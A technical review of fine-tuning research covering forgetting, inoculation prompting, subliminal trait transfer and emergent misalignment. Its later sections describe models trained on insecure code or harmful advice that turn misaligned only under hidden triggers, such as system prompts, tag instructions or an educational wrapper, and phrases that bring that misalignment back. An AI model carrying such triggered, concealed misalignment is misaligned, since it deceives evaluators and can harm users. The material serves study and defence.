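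Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, reach a related equation for training with a reward. They start from the known result that the best policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by an exponential of its reward. If the reward is a sum of contributions from separate concepts, then

log π*(y|x) = log π₀(y|x) + (1/β) Σ log cᵢ(x, y) + constant

Here π₀ is the original model, π* is the trained one, cᵢ scores how well answer y to prompt x expresses concept i, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. If an inoculation prompt already adds λ log c_u for an unwanted concept u, training has to add only the remaining (1/β − λ) log c_u. If λ is larger than 1/β, this coefficient is negative and training pushes against the concept.

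The same reasoning covers methods without a special prompt. Bhalla and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B traits such as overconfidence and cheerfulness by altering 5 percent of its training data, then tried four ways to suppress them. Inoculation prompts, steering vectors and subtracting the concept's score from the reward all reduced the traits substantially. Filtering out the tokens that expressed a trait was less reliable for diffuse traits. Subtracting the score adds no instruction that the model could tie the trait to, so removing the training signal is enough to prevent learning. Inoculation prompts may still work differently, and the derivation assumes that concepts are independent and that training reaches its optimum.

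Inoculation adapters separate the two explanations better. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) first train a LoRA adapter on the unwanted behaviour alone, using a different body of text. They freeze this adapter and attach it to the model while training a second adapter on data with both wanted and unwanted behaviour, then discard the first. In most of their nine setups, attaching the first adapter lowered the loss at the start of the second stage, so the data were less surprising.

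Two control adapters show how much the benefit depends on the adapter's content. A random adapter with the same norm gave about the same result as no inoculation. An adapter trained on an irrelevant trait somewhat reduced both the wanted and the unwanted behaviour, which looks like conditionalization. But it suppressed the unwanted behaviour significantly less than the matching adapter did. Both controls change the model's internal vectors during training, but only the matching adapter makes the unwanted behaviour expected. A smaller error therefore probably explains much of the benefit, and a changed key probably explains some of the rest.

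Inoculation adapters also work where a prompt cannot make the data less surprising. In one setup, Llama 3.1 70B was trained on French answers written in a letter-shifting cipher that it could not produce on request. An inoculation prompt did not stop it from learning the cipher. With an inoculation adapter, it learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, although the training data contained no unencoded French.

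Riché and colleagues looked for prompts that bring back the unwanted behaviour without asking for it. In three setups where inoculation prompts had left such triggers, the basic adapter added none, and an automated search in two of those setups found no new ones. Versions with trainable gates, which adjust the adapter's strength for each input, kept more of the wanted behaviour but left some triggers. The lack of triggers is weaker evidence of a smaller error than the results from the control adapters. The second adapter may still have learned some of the unwanted behaviour at keys that arise only while the first is attached, and no prompt can restore those keys.

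## Does overlap between keys predict which facts are lost?

In the memory view, a new fact harms an old one only if their keys overlap. Very many new facts with unfamiliar keys should therefore do less damage than a modest number with familiar keys. Kaplan and colleagues tested this prediction on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, and their experiments are the cleanest evidence for it.

Researchers first separated the effect of new facts from the effect of fine-tuning itself. They sorted real questions by whether the model always or never answered them correctly, fine-tuned it on 8,000 questions of each kind, and tested it on held-out known facts. In the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93 percent. As it then memorized the unknown answers, accuracy fell to 78 percent. A model fine-tuned only on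 known facts finished at 96 percent.

### City-like names and random identifiers

To vary the keys, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and taught the model which country each one is in. Some places had names recombined from the tokens of real place names, such as Bergadena, and others had identifiers like Loc_fcfb46ee. Both kinds used the same question template and pool of countries. The model learned all the new facts in every run, from a thousand facts to a million. Training on the recombined names lowered accuracy on held-out facts by several points even at small scales and by 39 points at a million facts, while training on the identifiers never lowered it by more than 4 points.

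The kind of answer made almost no difference. A million names caused a loss of 38 points when the answers were real or invented countries and 41 points when they were random labels. A million identifiers caused a loss of about 4 points in all three cases.

These results count against two other explanations. One is that fine-tuning teaches a model to answer confidently even when it doesn't know the answer, but training on identifiers would teach that just as well as training on names. The other is that new facts displace old ones because the model runs out of capacity, but a million identifiers should need at least as much capacity as a million names.

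Capacity does matter in a model that is nearly full. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models with 6 million parameters on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their other predictions. The model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. They estimate that a transformer can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so Qwen2.5-1.5B can store at least 3 billion bits. Recording a country for each of a million places takes only about 8 million bits. The experiment with invented places therefore provides little evidence about what happens when new facts alone would fill a model.

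Kaplan and colleagues also tested intermediate degrees of overlap by replacing one or two tokens of each invented name with tokens from identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the average cosine between the model's internal vectors for the invented places and for real cities. They then taught it 10,000 facts of each kind.

| Invented places | Cosine with real cities | Loss on held-out facts |
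|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The cosines in the table come from the last layer, but the order was the same at every layer past the earliest ones. However, the test compares groups of new facts, so it shows that more overlap leads to more forgetting, but not that the old facts with the most overlap are the ones lost.

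### From one write to a law of forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues derive a rule for the risk to an old fact by adding up the softmax writes of all the new ones. A new fact j changes the score of answer y at the old key by

η × [u_y·(u_a − ū)] × ρⱼ

where ρⱼ is the overlap between the two keys. Suppose the answers' output vectors are unrelated directions of length one in d dimensions. For most answers, the bracket is then a random number with a typical size of about 1/√d, as likely to be positive as negative. Random pushes partly cancel, so their squares add up instead of the pushes themselves. After M new facts, the typical change in a score is roughly

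η√(S/d), where S = ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρ_M²

The old fact has a margin m, which is the lead of its correct answer over the strongest competitor. The model loses the fact when some competitor gains more than m, so

chance of losing the fact ≈ g(m / (η√(S/d)))

where g is a decreasing function. Forgetting should increase with the accumulated squared overlap S and the learning rate η, and decrease with the margin m and the dimension d. Doubling every overlap should do as much harm as teaching four times as many facts.

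The formula doesn't predict how many facts the model will lose, because g is unknown. It also still assumes small steps and fixed keys. The derivation assumes that no two new facts share an answer, whereas in the experiment thousands of places shared each country. Kaplan and colleagues therefore use the formula only to rank conditions.

Overlap between keys correctly predicts the order of the four kinds of places in the table. The margin also seems to matter. In the original experiment, the model could answer some facts under some prompts but not others, so their margins were presumably small. Accuracy on these facts fell by about 21 points, compared with 13 for well-known facts. The result for barely known facts does not fit at all. Accuracy on them started at 15 to 17 percent and fell to 4 or 5 percent when the model trained only on well-known facts, but stayed at about 14 percent when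 the training data also included unknown facts.

The law also fails across different numbers of facts, at least if overlap means the cosines in the table. A million identifiers with a cosine of 0.45 give S = 202,500, while 10,000 names with a cosine of 0.71 give about 5,000. The identifiers should therefore have done far more damage, but they caused a drop of about 4 points, while the names caused a drop of 10.3.

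A likely reason is that most of the 0.45 comes from a component that all the keys share, like the one Abdulla and colleagues found in sentence vectors. Every example updates the weights along this component, so training soon corrects the errors the examples have in common, and later writes along it nearly cancel. If only the overlap above 0.45 counted, S would be about 680 for the 10,000 names and close to zero for the identifiers.

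### Penalizing changed answers instead of changed weights

The most effective remedy in these experiments was self-distillation. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on known facts for one pass and froze a copy as a teacher. They then trained on known and unknown facts together, with a penalty on the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the teacher's. With this penalty, accuracy on held-out facts fell by only about 2 points from its peak, instead of 15. The other methods in this table limit the weights instead, each at its best setting:

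| Method | Held-out facts | New facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Penalty on distance from earlier weights | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| The same, weighted by each weight's importance | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

The law suggests why. A penalty on the size of the weight change applies equally whether or not a write would damage old facts, whereas the KL penalty directly penalizes changes in the answers. The KL penalty applies only to the training questions, but the overlap that would spread damage to other questions also spreads the protection.

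Self-distillation may also work for the simpler reason that it makes the writes smaller. If the two terms of the loss have equal weight and the temperature (a setting that flattens or sharpens both sets of predictions) is 1, the loss is lowest when the new answer's probability is halfway between 1 and the teacher's value. If the teacher gives Greece a probability of 0.01, training stops at about 0.5. That is enough to make Greece the top answer, but it requires a change in log-odds of only 4.6, compared with 9.2 to reach 0.99. Kaplan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, which moves the stopping point somewhat.

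In a run with 10,000 invented names, applying the penalty to only the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position cut the loss from about 10 points to 3. With 76 random tokens, the loss stayed at about 10. Self-distillation reduced the drift in the model's internal vectors for held-out places from about 11 percent with standard training on names to about 5 percent, measured as one minus the cosine with their original direction. The drift was also about 5 percent with standard training on identifiers.

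Training only the attention blocks also protected old facts, leaving accuracy at 93.1 percent, but the model learned just 1 percent of the new facts. Training only the feed-forward blocks gave almost the same results as training everything. So the damage comes from storing new facts, and a developer who only wants to teach a format can avoid most of it by restricting which weights change. These runs all used one learning rate, so they don't show that attention can't store facts. The model learned only 8.6 percent of the new facts when just the down-projections were trained, even though editing methods treat those as the memory. According to an appendix to the paper, preventing forgetting requires training a single attention matrix rather than all the attention weights, which contradicts the figures for the small model.

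Marek and colleagues get similar protection by using text that the model writes itself. They gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that opens a text and let it continue freely. Then, while teaching it Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, they penalized changes in its predictions on the text it had written. This almost completely prevented losses on tests of science and general knowledge. A KL penalty on another model's pretraining data worked equally well, but ordinary training on those data caused more forgetting than no protection at all. According to the memory view, this is because ordinary training writes the model's errors on unfamiliar text into the weights, whereas a KL penalty has no error to correct until the model's predictions start to change.

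A developer can also keep new writes away from the keys that other inputs use. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, added key-value tables to a model with half a billion parameters. At each step, they updated only 512 of the 16,384 rows in each table, choosing rows that the model read much more for the medical training questions than for ordinary text. Accuracy on general trivia fell from 25.6 to 25.2 percent, while LoRA lowered it to 19.3 percent and full fine-tuning to 16.3 percent. The gain on medical questions was also smaller, at 2.5 points compared with 4.6 for LoRA and 5.4 for full fine-tuning. Because the tables first went through a separate round of training, the comparison does not isolate the effect of choosing rows.

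### Facts that disappear and come back

So far, a lost fact has meant one that the model no longer gives correctly when asked, but the fact may still be in the weights. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, taught a model about 100,000 invented people and then trained it on 20,000 new ones. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent. They then retrained it briefly on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the other half returned to nearly 100 percent when they retrained the model after the first 150 steps, and to 96 percent when they retrained it at the end of training. They call this recoverable drop in accuracy spurious forgetting.

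It resembles the fast loss of behaviour and slow loss of representations that Luo and colleagues found in their artificial grammar. In their experiments, pulling the weights toward their pretrained values delayed or prevented the slow loss. A weight penalty may therefore help against slow drift even though it does little against interference from overlapping facts.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* that some forgotten facts come back without retraining on old data. They pretrained a small transformer on the biographies of two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B. For each attribute, such as birthplace or employer, they gave half of the possible answers to group A and the other half to group B. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people.

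When the new people's answers came from both halves, the model slowly forgot both groups. When the answers came only from B's half, it kept most of what it knew about B, but its recall of A fell to 12 percent in about 50 steps. Recall of A partly recovered as training on the same new people continued, then eroded again. At the lowest point, the correct answer still ranked first among the answers in A's half for 86 percent of A's facts.

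Key overlap alone cannot explain why A collapsed and B did not. Both groups had the same kinds of names and the same sentence templates, so their keys should overlap equally with the new keys.

### A memory whose keys share a part

Palit and colleagues reproduced the collapse, recovery and erosion in a small memory. Each key is the sum of a part that all facts share and a part of its own:

k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e

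Here μ is the same unit vector for every fact, and e is a separate random unit vector for each one. Any two keys overlap by α plus a small random amount. In the simulations, α is 0.5 and the random amount is typically below 0.1. A first matrix turns the key into a hidden vector, normalization rescales that vector to a fixed length, and a second matrix turns it into scores for the answers.

A training step on the new facts moves each old fact's hidden vector by minus a weighted sum of the new facts' gradients, each taken at that new fact's own hidden vector. The weight on each gradient is the overlap between the new fact's key and the old fact's key. Part of this overlap is the same for all pairs of facts, and it moves every old vector by −α times the average gradient. The rest is random and varies in sign, so its effects mostly cancel at first.

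If all the new answers are in B's half, the errors all push probability toward that half, so the old vectors all shift in a direction that favours it. Answers from B's half then outrank the correct answers for facts about A, but the answers in A's half keep their order relative to each other because the shift affects them all equally. If the new answers come from both halves, the vectors shift by nearly as much, but the push toward either half is about ten times weaker.

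Normalization is what reverses the shift. For a typical new fact, let s be the length of the shared shift and σ the length of the fact's own part of the hidden vector. The correct answer's lead over the model's current prediction is then proportional to

(sγ_shared + σγ_own) / √(s² + σ²)

where each γ measures how strongly that direction favours the correct answer. Differentiating with respect to s gives

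σ(σγ_shared − sγ_own) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

The shift grows when this is positive and shrinks when it is negative, at a speed proportional to α. Early in training, γ_shared is positive because the shared direction helps, and γ_own is negative because the new facts' own parts still point to wrong answers, so both terms increase the shift. Once the predictions have moved to the correct half, γ_shared is close to zero because the shared direction doesn't distinguish between the answers in that half. When the model has learned the individual answers, γ_own becomes positive and the shift starts to shrink.

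With σ = 1 and s = 2, for example, normalization reduces a fact's own part to 1/√5, or about 45 percent, of its original strength. This reduction helps a new fact while its own part is wrong but hurts it once that part is right. Training then removes the shift to help the new facts, which also restores the old facts' own parts. Without normalization, only γ_shared remains in the derivative, so training does not reverse the shift and the collapse is permanent.

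The random overlaps between keys cause the later erosion. They shift the memory's output for each old fact in a slightly different way, and the shifts accumulate because nothing reverses them. When the simulated memory got a fact about A wrong, it gave the answer of the new fact with the nearest key twice as often as that of a random new fact. The overlap prediction therefore holds for individual facts in this memory, but it applies to the part of the key that is specific to each fact.

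### Removing the shift from trained models

If the shared shift causes the collapse, removing it should restore recall of the old facts. In the transformer trained on biographies, Palit and colleagues averaged the change in scores over all of A's facts about the same attribute and subtracted this average from each fact's scores. With this correction, recall of A stayed almost perfect during the period when it had collapsed before, and only the slow erosion remained.

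That transformer had no feed-forward blocks, so it had to store its facts in attention. The attention matrices that determine what content passes between tokens accounted for 84 percent of the shift, and those that determine where attention goes accounted for 11 percent. A second transformer had feed-forward blocks, which accounted for about half of the shift. Its recall of A fell only to 53 percent, and subtracting the average raised it to 99 percent.

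The timing also fits. Recall of A in the attention-only model reached its lowest point between step 34 and step 100 across five combinations of learning rate and batch size, but the model always recalled 36 to 44 percent of the new facts at that point. With 125 new people instead of 500, the low point came when the model recalled 89 percent of the new facts. In the simulated memory, the turning point came when γ_own became positive, regardless of the number of new facts.

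To test a pretrained model, they fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on one of two sets of new facts and tracked its recall of 422 facts about other subjects. It recalled 87 percent of these before fine-tuning. One set gave invented people random employers, birthplaces, citizenships and languages. The other gave the manufacturers of real products unfamiliar to the model. No new answer began with the same token as an old one. At several points during fine-tuning, they took the total change in each weight matrix, removed its largest singular component (the outer product that accounts for more of the change than any other), and tested the edited model.

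| New facts | Step | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, edited | New facts, as trained | New facts, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

The component they removed held only about 15 percent of the squared norm of a typical update. Removing a random component of the same size did not change recall of the old facts. Their edit also removed some of the new knowledge, but it did more than undo training. When the edited model knew 34 percent of the manufacturers, it recalled 88 percent of the old facts. The unedited model recalled 73 percent when it knew the same share of manufacturers.

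With the invented people, recall of the old facts began to recover on its own as training continued, but with the real products it kept falling. Palit and colleagues attribute this to the names. An invented person's name gives no clue to the answer, so the shared direction stops being useful once predictions are in the right region. With cars, the shift keeps helping and training never removes it, because a car's name is evidence that its manufacturer is a carmaker. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the two datasets differ in other ways and the results come from a single small model.

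### What the shared shift changes in the linear account

The linear write rule is enough to explain the collapse, because errors in the same direction add up at a shared key. The recovery does not fit a purely linear memory, because training on new facts alone would not be expected to undo what it had written at the shared part of the keys. A forecast made from the first few steps could predict the collapse correctly but be wrong about which facts the model knows at the end.

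The shared-key model also helps explain why a million identifiers did so little harm. Kaplan and colleagues assigned countries about equally often and tested the model on places in the same countries, so the shared part of the keys was unlikely to favour any answer. Names, by contrast, also overlap with real cities in the specific part of the key, where pushes accumulate. When the answers were random labels, a shared shift toward the labels should have hidden the real countries, but the identifiers lowered the score by only 4 points. The training data also contained known facts, which may have limited the shift. In the simulated memory, replaying 16 of the 128 old facts raised the lowest recall of the others from 17 to 50 percent.

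The evidence for forecasting from similarity is much weaker with ordinary fine-tuning data. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, fine-tuned OLMo models on 85 tasks and measured how much worse each model became at predicting about 140,000 documents from its pretraining data. In the smaller model, with 1 billion parameters, the damage had a correlation of only 0.02 with the similarity between a task's and a document's internal vectors, and 0.06 with their gradient overlap. Even the linear forecast calculated after training, which is the inner product of a document's gradient and the actual weight change, had a correlation of about zero with the damage.

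Jin and Ren explained over half of the variation more simply, by multiplying one number for how much harm each task does by one number for how fragile each document is. We would expect this if most of the damage came from a shift that affects everything, and documents differed mainly in their margins. But Jin and Ren did not look for a shared shift, and a document of up to 2,048 tokens involves so many keys that averaging over them could hide real overlaps.

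The pattern was still useful for preventing forgetting. After measuring the damage to 30 documents, Jin and Ren could estimate the damage to the rest from how other tasks had affected the documents. In most of their tests, replaying the documents with the highest estimated damage reduced forgetting more than replaying random ones, whereas choosing documents by gradient overlap was no better than choosing them at random.

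## Do shared prompt tokens carry trained behaviour to unrelated questions?

In Palit and colleagues' small memory, the part of the key that all facts share carried a sudden shift to every old fact. In chat models, the shared part is text that anyone can read, a template that software wraps around each question before the model sees it. The template contains markers that show where each speaker's turn begins, and often a system prompt, an instruction placed ahead of the conversation. A request for medical advice and a request for a poem have different words in the middle but the same tokens around them.

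Tokens before the question, such as those in the system prompt, have identical keys in every conversation that opens the same way. A left-to-right language model computes its internal vector for each token from that token and the earlier ones, so the question cannot affect these keys. Keys at the markers after the question vary with the question. Attention passes information from all these tokens to the answer, so a write at the system prompt can change the answer to any question.

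Suppose a memory's output is the sum of two lookups, one at a template token and one at a token specific to the question. The keys are orthogonal with length one, and the weights start at zero. If we train the memory to return 1 for a single question, gradient descent raises both lookups to 0.5, so half of the trained behaviour appears on every other question with the same template. With N training questions, the template's lookup rises N times as much as each question's own, because every example raises it, and it ends at N/(N + 1). After training on 100 questions, 99 percent of the behaviour appears on any new question with the template token, and it disappears if we replace that token with an unrelated one. Repeating the same questions does not change this split.

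The Piggyback Hypothesis, from June 2026, applies this idea to emergent misalignment, suggesting that template tokens carry the harmful behaviour to unrelated questions. Small changes to the start of the template reportedly make misaligned models give aligned answers again, and a regularized form of training reportedly reduces off-topic generalization by 54.3 percent on average. The memory view predicts both effects. But an unfamiliar template might also disrupt a model for other reasons, and training that stops a behaviour from becoming associated with the template might only associate it with something else.

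### Animal preferences in number sequences

In subliminal learning, a teacher model with a trait such as a preference for cats generates sequences of numbers, and a student model trains on those numbers alone. The student often picks up the trait, although the numbers have no apparent connection to it.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this transfer depends on shared tokens. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 number sequences with one system prompt, then asked for its favourite animal with either the same prompt or a different one. Qwen's default system prompt identifies the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud, and the alternative replaces those names with ChatGPT and OpenAI. The table gives the share of answers that named the teacher's animal, at the adapter rank that worked best with the default prompt.

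| Animal | Rank | Trained and tested with default prompt | Trained with default, tested with ChatGPT prompt | Trained and tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 8 | 39.0% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Wolf | 32 | 50.4% | 19.9% | 95.7% |
| Owl | 64 | 21.4% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Eagle | 128 | 71.9% | 11.7% | 7.9% |

Changing the prompt after training greatly weakened the preference for all four animals. The 19.9 percent for wolves is probably close to the untrained model's rate with the ChatGPT prompt, because students trained with an empty prompt named wolves almost as often when tested with the ChatGPT prompt.

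The wolf results are also evidence against the idea that the preference disappears simply because an unfamiliar prompt disturbs the student. At rank 8, students trained with the ChatGPT prompt named wolves 97.9 percent of the time with that prompt and 0.9 percent with Qwen's default, even though the default was the prompt most familiar to the model before fine-tuning.

The last column is harder to explain with the memory view. Cat, owl and eagle students saw the same ChatGPT prompt in training and testing, so the keys at that prompt matched exactly, but they showed little or no preference. In these experiments, shared tokens therefore seem necessary but not sufficient.

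Nief and colleagues then switched the adapter on at some tokens and off at others. When it was on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, students kept most of their preference for cats or eagles. When it was on at every token except that one, the preference disappeared. This is the cleanest control because the prompt is the same in both cases.

Most of the effect came from feed-forward blocks in the first half of the model, roughly where knowledge-editing methods write facts about a named subject. Nief and colleagues also copied the down-projection outputs from these blocks into an untouched model given the ChatGPT prompt, and the preference appeared. This worked at many positions but not at the last token before the answer, which suggests that attention has to carry the signal from earlier tokens.

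These results make accidental triggers likely. If a developer supplies no system prompt, Qwen2.5 uses its default, so the same sentence appears in every training example and every ordinary test. When Nief and colleagues explicitly set the system prompt to empty at test time, the cat students' rate fell from 39.0 to 2.6 percent. A company that tests a model only with its own system prompt could therefore miss a trait that appears with the default one. Even a meaningless system prompt can be a trigger. Nonsense about a ceiling fan, used in training and testing, raised the rate for eagles to as much as 46 percent, though it barely changed the rate for wolves. Some transfer remained even when the system prompt was empty in both training and testing, and it came from the template's markers.

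### Rank, penalties and the amount of data

Nief and colleagues also found that transfer rose and then fell as they increased the adapter's rank, and that it vanished under full fine-tuning. They concluded that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, attributed the rise at low ranks to using the same learning rate for every rank, when low ranks need a higher one. When they tuned the learning rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily up to rank 256. With 25,800 examples, a rank-1 student named cats 87 percent of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3 percent of the time. With 500,000 examples, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly.

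New examples increased the students' preference much more than repeated ones did. Feng and colleagues trained students for 40 passes over the same 10,000 sequences, and the higher-rank students still showed less preference than after two passes over 25,800. The two-lookup memory predicts this, because the template's share of the write depends on the number of different questions. But it underestimates how much data is needed. In that memory, a hundred questions are enough to put nearly all of the write on the template, while full fine-tuning needed far more than 25,800 sequences.

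Penalties on the size of the weights also increased transfer. With 10,000 examples, a rank-128 student named cats 0 percent of the time without a penalty and 78 percent with a penalty on the squares of the adapter's weights. The penalty also cut the update's effective rank from about 37 to 1.4. In the two-lookup memory, storing a behaviour once at the template adds 1 to the sum of squared weights, while storing it separately for 100 questions adds 100. A general penalty on size therefore favours storing the behaviour at the template, which spreads it furthest.

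A rival account attributes the effect to a single steering vector. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) measured how training shifts the student's activations at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The shift closely matched the one the teacher's system prompt causes. Undoing the student's shift along this direction removed more than half of the trait.

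This is compatible with a write at shared tokens, which can act like a steering vector. Blank and colleagues also propose how training on numbers can make a student model favour cats, which shared keys leave unexplained. In their account, a vector that makes a model favour cats also slightly changes which numbers it writes, so a student can predict those numbers better by learning the vector.

Some of their narrower conclusions have not held up. They found that steering could not induce preferences for rabbits or frogs and that these preferences did not transfer, but Feng and colleagues got strong transfer for both at rank 1. They also concluded that transfer needs an optimizer like Adam, but Feng and colleagues got it with plain gradient descent and enough different examples.

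In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found transfer when they combined plain gradient descent with full fine-tuning in a base model with 160 million parameters. Base models have had no chat training, so chat-template markers can't be the only possible carrier. They also replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that kept only how often each number occurred. The draws preserved 40 to 92 percent of the transfer in small Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 percent in larger OLMo models. Nothing in a prompt predicts a random draw, so the student can learn only a general tendency, which training would naturally attach to whatever the examples have in common.

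### Phrases that switch misalignment on

Misalignment can depend on shared text in a similar way. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained three models on harmful medical advice, with no good examples for contrast. Every training question ended with an instruction to put the answer between start and end tags. The models gave misaligned answers to general questions 12.2 to 22.8 percent of the time when the instruction was included, and 0.0 to 1.0 percent of the time when it was not.

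This does not necessarily contradict the Piggyback Hypothesis, because a rate near zero can occur even if the chat template, which was presumably there in both tests, carries some of the behaviour. A memory with two shared pieces of text would store about half of the behaviour at each, so removing the instruction should leave the half on the template. If training raises the probability of a misaligned answer from 0.1 to 20 percent, half of that change, measured in log-odds, raises it only to about 1.6 percent.

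Saxena argues that the models respond to the meaning of the trigger, because reworded versions of the instruction still produced misaligned answers 10.0 to 11.2 percent of the time. But the rewordings all kept the words "start" and "end". In a second experiment, the trained trigger was "it looks like a duck". The variants worked about as well, but they all mentioned a duck, so neither experiment can separate the effect of meaning from that of shared tokens.

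*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) offers a better comparison, using an invented token in the system prompts during training on risky advice. Negating the prompt or replacing the token with English synonyms often still produced misaligned answers, although the strength varied widely between runs. The behaviour therefore doesn't require the exact token, and because it also appears when the prompt is negated, the model is not simply following the instruction. Overlapping keys could explain both results, because prompts with synonyms or negation probably produce internal vectors similar to those of the original prompt.

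The template cannot be the whole explanation for broad misalignment, because fine-tuning would then affect all questions equally. Li and colleagues instead found that prompts further from the training data tended to get less harmful answers. Saxena's results with financial advice also suggest this. Without the trigger, those models were still misaligned 6 to 16 percent of the time, perhaps because general questions about money already resemble the training data.

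Emergent misalignment also occurs in full fine-tuning. This is consistent with the memory view, since full fine-tuning also writes at template tokens. But *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* reports that full fine-tuning of the same Qwen model on bad medical advice made about 22 percent of its answers misaligned, compared with only 0.3 percent for insecure code. Both datasets used the same template, so shared tokens can't explain the difference. The template was plain text without chat markers, so misalignment does not need the markers, though every example still shared the template's text.

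### Is the behaviour gone or only hidden?

Changing the template could lower the measured rate of misalignment just by making the model's answers incoherent, because the usual scoring does not count incoherent answers as misaligned. Domingues and colleagues warn more generally that standard scores can confuse misalignment with a loss of ability. A good test therefore also reports coherence, and runs the same prompts on the original model and on a model fine-tuned on harmless data.

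*Conditional misalignment* includes such controls. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1 percent of its answers were misaligned when the questions had a similar educational wrapper. A model trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wrapper. Fine-tuning must therefore have tied the misalignment to that kind of prompt, since the prompt alone did not cause it. The comparison tests whether a prompt can bring misalignment back, and does not rule out that an unusual template could suppress it by confusing the model.

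In the same paper, GPT-4o trained on 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent good chat answers looked aligned in standard tests, but 22.3 percent of its answers were misaligned when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. The memory view predicts this, because the good answers correct only the errors at tokens they share with the code examples.

The trigger can also be much more ordinary than the training data. After GPT-4.1 had learned to write insecure code under a prompt that called it a malicious, evil assistant, the prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought back misaligned answers. It had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

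Further training can remove more of the behaviour. When researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 good answers, its misalignment rate with the Python prompt fell to 0.41 percent, which was still about ten times the rate without the prompt. In one test of inoculation prompting, training GPT-4.1 on its own answers also helped. The model then gave misaligned answers only with the exact training prompt, and did so 11.6 percent of the time, compared with 21.6 percent when the training answers came from another model.

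A penalty that keeps writes off the template would have the same problem. In the two-lookup memory, holding the template's lookup at zero makes training store the behaviour at each question's own token, so it doesn't carry over to new questions. But real training questions share much more than a template. Medical questions, for example, share words about symptoms and treatment, and a write blocked at the template could move to those words. To find out whether the Piggyback remedy removes misalignment or only moves it to other shared tokens, researchers would have to test the treated models on general questions that use the vocabulary and format of the training data.

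## Can the first update forecast broad misalignment?

Testing a fine-tuned model with many kinds of prompt can reveal misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, but it requires training the model first. The memory view suggests a check that developers can run before fine-tuning. The first update depends only on the training data and the original model, so they can calculate it and see whether it pushes answers to unrelated questions toward misalignment.

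### What the first step does to unrelated answers

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf made this calculation for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Each test prompt came with two fixed answers of similar length, one misaligned and one aligned. The margin was the log-probability of the misaligned answer minus that of the aligned one. Both answers came from already misaligned models, so a change of style alone is unlikely to move the margin. In the original model, the margin averaged −79 nats, a strong preference for the aligned answers.

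Nadaf estimated the effect of Adam's first step by taking its inner product with the gradient of a test prompt's margin. That step keeps only the sign of each weight's gradient. Suppose a model has two weights, and the margin rises by 3 nats for each unit added to the first and falls by 1 nat for each unit added to the second. If a dataset's first step raises both weights by one unit, the reading is 3 − 1 = 2. If it raises the first by one unit and lowers the second by one unit, the reading is 3 + 1 = 4. The reading is a gradient overlap, except that keeping only the signs discards the size of the errors. It can therefore test the direction of the first write, but not whether surprising data cause a larger one.

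The main comparison was between insecure code and the same code with requests that present it as teaching material. In the original research on emergent misalignment, the educational version caused little broad misalignment. In 69 percent of 75 groups of prompts, the step on insecure code pushed harder toward misaligned answers than the step on educational code. The average difference was only about 7 percent of the push the two datasets shared, but it was too consistent to be chance.

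The readings for other data count against using this as a warning sign. The table gives the cosine between each direction and the margin's gradient:

| Direction | Cosine |
|---|---|
| First step on insecure code | 0.0194 |
| First step on the same code, educational requests | 0.0179 |
| First step on secure code | 0.0184 |
| First step on harmless chat | 0.0235 |
| First step on insecure code, answers shuffled among requests | 0.0317 |
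| Complete updates of three misaligned models | 0.0028 to 0.0037 |
| Random direction | 0.000003 |

A developer who screened datasets by this reading would reject harmless chat before rejecting insecure code. Awasthi and colleagues proved that gradient overlap can make spillover unavoidable, but in this model the gradients of harmless text also overlap with those of misaligned answers. Nadaf could not explain the push that the datasets share. The chat template may contribute, because it would give the datasets some keys in common with the test prompts, but that would not explain why the push is toward misaligned answers.

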